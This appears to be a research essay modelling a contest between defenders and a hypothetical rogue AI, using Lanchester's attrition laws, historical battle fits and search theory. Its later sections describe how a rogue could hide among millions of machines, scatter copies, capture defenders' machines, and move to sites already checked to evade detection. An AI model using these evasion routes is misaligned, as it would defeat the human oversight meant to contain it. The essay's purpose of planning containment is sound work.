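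Counts of newly found vulnerabilities can't show which side gains more either. Before Mythos, the record for one month was about 490 flaws rated high or critical, according to Epoch AI (2026), and the number has since jumped. Better AI almost certainly explains some of the increase, but more people may also be looking. Defenders found many of these flaws, so a rise in the count can mean that defense is improving.

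The rate among individuals may have held steady because defenders kept up with attackers, or because criminals are short of something other than exploits, such as ways to turn access into money. A rogue AI that wanted chips or passwords might not have that problem.

In 197 of the 289 attacks recorded on the website, AI only assisted a person, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. Attacks by AI agents working alone would be closer to what a rogue AI could do, but there are too few of them to show whether defenders are keeping up.

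## When superior numbers compound: Lanchester's laws

A larger workforce could be worth more than its size suggests if the two sides wear each other down. A side that removes some of its opponent's workers then loses fewer of its own, which lets it remove still more. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out the mathematics in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Under his equations, a lead of 100 to 1 in numbers would count as 10,000 to 1 in the best case for the defenders, and as 100 to 1 or less in other cases.

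### Deriving the two laws

Suppose one army has *A* fighters and the other has *B*. Each fighter in the first army disables *a* opponents per hour, and each fighter in the second disables *b*. These rates measure the quality of the fighters.

In a narrow mountain pass, only the front ranks can fight. If E fighters from each side can engage at a time, then:

first army's losses per hour = b × E

second army's losses per hour = a × E

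Whatever E is, the first army loses b/a fighters for every one the second loses, so it wins if a × A is larger than b × B. Under this linear law, an army's fighting strength is the quality of its fighters times their number.

On open ground with rifles, everyone can shoot at anyone:

first army's losses per hour = b × B

second army's losses per hour = a × A

Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, divide one equation by the other and add up the small changes over the battle to show that a × A² − b × B² stays constant. If that value starts out positive, only the second army can shrink to zero, so the first army wins. Under this square law, an army's fighting strength is its quality times the square of its numbers.

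Suppose 1,000 fighters face 500 of equal quality under the square law. At the start, the larger army inflicts twice as many losses on half as many people, so the smaller one shrinks four times as fast in proportion to its size. The difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays fixed at 1,000² − 500², or 750,000. When the smaller army is gone, the larger one has √750,000 fighters left, or about 866. Under the linear law, the armies lose fighters one for one, and 500 survive.

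In a battle of 100,000 against 1,000 equally good fighters, the larger side would lose 1,000 fighters under the linear law and only 5 under the square law. To make up for its numbers, the smaller side would need fighters 100 times as good under the linear law and 10,000 times as good under the square law. In Anthropic's test of writing exploits for Firefox, Mythos succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6. If a rogue AI had that advantage in quality, a defender's lead of 100 to 1 in numbers would barely outweigh it under the linear law, but under the square law the defenders would still be about 110 times as strong.

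Johnson and MacKay illustrate the difference with two fights on the American plains, both at odds of roughly 25 to 1. In 1866, 2,000 warriors surrounded Captain William Fetterman's 81 men and killed them all. The next year Crazy Horse attacked a small force that had taken cover behind wagons. His warriors came up a narrow ravine where only those in front could shoot, and after several hours they withdrew. The soldiers' new rifles also helped them hold out.

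Under the square law, dividing a force also weakens it. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, imagines a red army with twice as many units as a green army whose units are three times as effective. Red wins, because 2² is more than 3. But if green can fight the two halves of the red army one after the other, green wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

### Tests on real battles

Engel concluded in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) that the square law held for the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. The United States landed 54,000 troops on the first day and another 19,000 within a week, against about 21,500 Japanese. Engel's fit implies that each Japanese soldier put about five times as many opponents out of action per day as each American did.

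Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated Engel's analysis with modern computing. The fits were compared by R², which is 1 when a model matches the data perfectly and 0 when it explains none of the variation. R² was 0.994 for the square law, 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they would if most deaths came from disease.

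These scores are weaker evidence for the models than they look. Historians have daily casualty figures only for the Americans, so a model could include almost any pattern of Japanese losses between the first day and the last. Many mixtures of the laws scored above 0.99. Stymfal also compared running totals of American troops, and much of the change in those totals came from reinforcements, which were an input to every model.

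For the Ardennes and Kursk, two other battles of the Second World War, researchers have daily figures for both sides. Jerome Bracken studied ten days of the Ardennes campaign and favored the linear law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many versions fit about equally well, which explains why earlier studies disagreed, and that none of the basic laws fits well. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, collect the scores, including those from another study of Kursk by Lucas and John Dinges:

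| Battle and study | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, Stymfal | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Kursk, Lucas and Dinges | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Kursk, Lucas and Turkes | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Ardennes, Lucas and Turkes | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Pincombe and colleagues also tested the laws without fitting any coefficients. At Kursk, the Soviets lost more soldiers for each German loss on days when they outnumbered the Germans more heavily, whereas the square law predicts that they would lose fewer. The weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle, although Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers fire more.

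In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), Christopher Lawrence, who managed the databases on both battles, counts nine tests of the equations on land warfare. None of them established the square law, and he says they didn't really establish the linear law either. His list starts in 1977, so it leaves out Engel's earlier test.

A high score for a law fitted after a battle is weak evidence for that law, because the researcher sets the quality of each side's fighters to match the known result. Nobody has those numbers beforehand. When Lucas and Dinges split Kursk into four phases, with separate coefficients for each, the scores for all three laws rose to about 0.8. A model that ignored troop numbers and used the average losses in each phase also scored 0.8. MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. A contest with a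 rogue AI would be even harder to predict, because there is no earlier one to base estimates on.

### Ants and termites

Experiments with insects avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the size of each army. In *Ant warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) describe battles between 20 Australian meat ants and up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose one-on-one. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers and others in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died among the strips, where the Argentine ants could not easily surround them.

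This supports Lanchester's idea that open ground favors numbers, but it doesn't show that strength grows with the square of numbers. In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested the square law more directly by staging 27 battles in small dishes, each with 50 termites split 40 against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. In videos, termites killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby, a mechanism that isn't in Lanchester's equations.

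*Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) gives a reason to expect a numerical advantage to matter less than the square law predicts. When nine attackers are already fighting one victim, a tenth adds little. In one version of the model, a group kills at half its maximum rate when it outnumbers its opponents 3:1. By that formula, increasing the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 raises the killing rate by only about 26%.

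These alternatives make a large difference to how much quality a lead of 100 to 1 can offset:

| Rule | Advantage in quality that a lead of 100 to 1 offsets |
|---|---|
| Square law | 10,000 to 1 |
| Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, half speed at 3 to 1 | about 290 to 1 |
| Linear law | 100 to 1 |
| Dean Hartley's fit to a range of battles, as MacKay reports it | about 25 to 1 |
| Logarithmic law | none |

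In Hartley's fit, an army's strength grows with its numbers raised to the power 0.7, so doubling an army makes it only about 60% stronger. The evidence from battles gives defenders no good reason to count on strength growing faster than the linear law predicts.

### What counts as a loss between AI systems

An operator can restart a stopped AI instance from a saved copy within minutes, whereas a dead soldier is a permanent loss. Shutting down 500 of the rogue's 1,000 instances would achieve little if the rogue had spare machines to run them on. To do lasting damage, defenders would have to take something the rogue can't replace quickly, such as a server, a cloud account, stolen passwords or the money to rent more chips. It is therefore more useful to measure attrition in lost machines or accounts than in stopped instances.

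The rogue has less reason to attack the defenders' instances. It wants chips and access, and its 1,000 instances could not put many of the defenders' 100,000 out of action. If it doesn't try, Lanchester's equation for the defenders' losses no longer applies. With 100 times as many instances, the defenders would clear the rogue's machines up to 100 times as fast, but their advantage wouldn't compound, because they would have no losses to avoid.

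The rogue gains more by capturing the defenders' machines than by shutting them down. If it shut down the machines running 1,000 defender instances, the defenders' advantage would fall from 100:1 to 99:1. If it captured those machines and ran itself on them, it would have 2,000 instances against 99,000, and the ratio would fall to about 50:1. Lanchester's laws have no term for capture. When the defenders take back enough machines to run 1,000 instances, they grow by only 1%, though the records on those machines may help them find others the rogue is using.

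Which law applies depends on how the two sides inflict losses:

| Situation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know where all of the other's machines are, everyone can attack at once, and losses last | Square law | Each side's losses depend only on the other's numbers |
| A narrow entry point or an approval step admits a fixed number of attackers at a time | Linear law | Extra instances wait their turn |
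| Each side must search for the other | Linear law | Both sides' losses depend on both numbers |
| The rogue's machines give themselves away by their own mistakes, however many defenders watch | Logarithmic law | The rogue's losses depend only on its own numbers |
| Stopped instances restart elsewhere, or captured machines change sides | None of these | Losses don't last, or they add to the other side |

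The rogue would probably hide while the defenders work from known addresses. The military analyst Seymour Deitchman published a model of this kind of fight in 1962 to describe guerrilla warfare. In his model, hidden attackers aim at targets they can see, while the people under attack fire into the area where the attackers might be.

Suppose the rogue's R instances each hide on a different one of H machines, and each of the D defender instances inspects s machines a day. Each rogue instance puts r defender instances out of action a day. Then:

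rogue's losses per day = s × D × R / H

defenders' losses per day = r × R

Dividing and adding up as before shows that the defenders win if s × D² is larger than 2 × r × H × R. The defenders' strength grows with the square of their numbers, while the rogue's grows in proportion to its numbers and to the number of places it can hide.

Suppose the rogue can hide on any of H = 10 million machines, and each defender instance inspects 300 machines a day. If each of the 1,000 rogue instances puts one defender instance out of action a day, the defenders need about 8,200 instances to win, a lead of roughly 8 to 1. With 100 million places to hide, they need about 26 to 1. These rates are invented, but they show that superior numbers can defeat a hidden rogue if searchers recognize it when they reach it, and that hiding mainly gives the rogue more time.

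### Searching for a hidden rogue

The mathematics of searching grew out of submarine hunting. According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), it began in a US Navy research group during the Second World War. The basic formula for the chance of finding a hidden target is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−k)

Here k is the amount of searching divided by the size of the area, and e is about 2.718. The formula comes from splitting the search into n small pieces placed at random. Each piece has a k/n chance of finding the target, so the chance that they all miss is (1 − k/n)^n, which approaches e^(−k) as n grows. Rescue teams use the formula when searching for lost hikers. In ASRC's *Search Planning Worksheet* (2012), the amount of searching is the number of searchers times the distance each walks.

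With 10 million machines and 300 inspections per instance per day, 1,000 defender instances make 300,000 inspections a day, so k is 0.03 after one day. The chance of finding the rogue depends on how many sites it uses:

| Defender instances searching | k after one day | Chance of finding a given site | Chance of finding all of ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% | almost 0 |
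| 100,000 | 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 200,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 98% |

Diminishing returns from adding searchers set in later when the rogue AI is more scattered. If it has one site, the first 100,000 searchers provide nearly all the benefit, and another 100,000 raise the chance of finding it by five percentage points. If it has copies in ten places and the defenders have to find every one, the second 100,000 help much more.

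Extra searchers also find the rogue sooner, and search time falls in proportion to their number. On average, 1,000 instances would need 33 days to find a given site, and 100,000 would need 8 hours. If the rogue doubled in size every ten days, it would grow tenfold in 33 days but only about 2% in 8 hours.

The same numbers determine how many searchers the defenders need to stop a hidden rogue from growing. A rogue that doubles every ten days adds about 7% to its machines per day, and every 1,000 searchers find about 3% of its machines per day. The rogue therefore shrinks if more than about 2,300 instances are searching for it, and grows if there are fewer. Neither of Lanchester's laws has this kind of threshold. Defenders just below it lose slowly, and when they are far above it, additional searchers only help them win sooner.

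The formula assumes random search. Computers can keep a list of the machines they have checked, so defenders could do better than ships at sea. If inspections never missed, 100,000 instances sharing one list would check all 10 million machines once in 8 hours and find a rogue that stayed where it was. Random search would have only a 63% chance of finding it with the same effort. But the rogue could move to a machine that had already been checked. Each move would give the defenders another chance to notice it. Nakai (1988) notes that a target that can choose to evade calls for game theory, since each side's best plan then depends on the other's.

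A more serious problem is that defenders can't inspect every machine, because some owners and countries won't cooperate. If there is a 20% chance that the rogue is on one of those machines, the defenders' chance of finding it can't exceed 80%, however many instances they run. The exponential formula also assumes that search effort is equally effective everywhere. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called the formula fairly realistic for many military uses but said it had definite drawbacks in others.

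Searchers looking for something that may no longer exist must decide when to stop. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, uses the theory to estimate how much people should search without finding a pest before they conclude that they have eradicated it. Suppose that after a shutdown the defenders think there is an even chance that one copy of the rogue has survived. If 100,000 instances search for a day and find nothing, that chance falls to about 5%. If a surviving copy has a 20% chance of being out of reach, the chance falls only to about 19% after the same search, and further searching can't bring it below about 17%.

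### After the rogue is exposed

Once the defenders find a site, they can have hundreds of instances study one server instead of spreading them over 10 million machines. A lead in numbers could then start to compound.

The gain would come mostly from information. A captured server may hold passwords, payment records or the addresses of other sites. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, investigators could count the agents that had used a shared message board. If each site leads investigators to more than one other on average, finds will multiply until investigators have uncovered most of the network. A careful rogue could keep information about its other sites off each server, but agents at different sites would then have trouble dividing work or sharing what they learned.

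Under the square law, the rogue also becomes weaker in a fight the more it scatters its instances to avoid detection. Suppose it has 1,000 instances at ten sites of 100, and the defenders send 1,000 instances of equal quality. Defenders who attacked the sites one at a time would win with about 949 instances left. If all 1,000 rogue instances fought together, the two sides would destroy each other. Under the linear law, scattering does not weaken the rogue.

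This advantage depends on the other sites staying put while defenders deal with the first. Since the rogue could copy itself elsewhere, defenders would usually do better to strike every known site at once, as with any intruder. With 100,000 instances, they could assign 10,000 to each of ten sites. But most of those instances would add little, because cutting off a server takes seconds once someone with authority approves it.

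After exposure, the time owners take to agree to a shutdown may therefore matter more than the number of searchers. Suppose the owners of hijacked machines take a week on average to shut them down. The defenders then remove about 14% of the rogue's machines per day, whether 1,000 or 100,000 instances are working on the case. That is enough to shrink a rogue that doubles every ten days, which adds about 7% a day, but not one that doubles every three days, which adds about 26%. If hosting companies had agreed in advance to cut off hijacked machines within a day, the defenders could shrink the faster rogue too.
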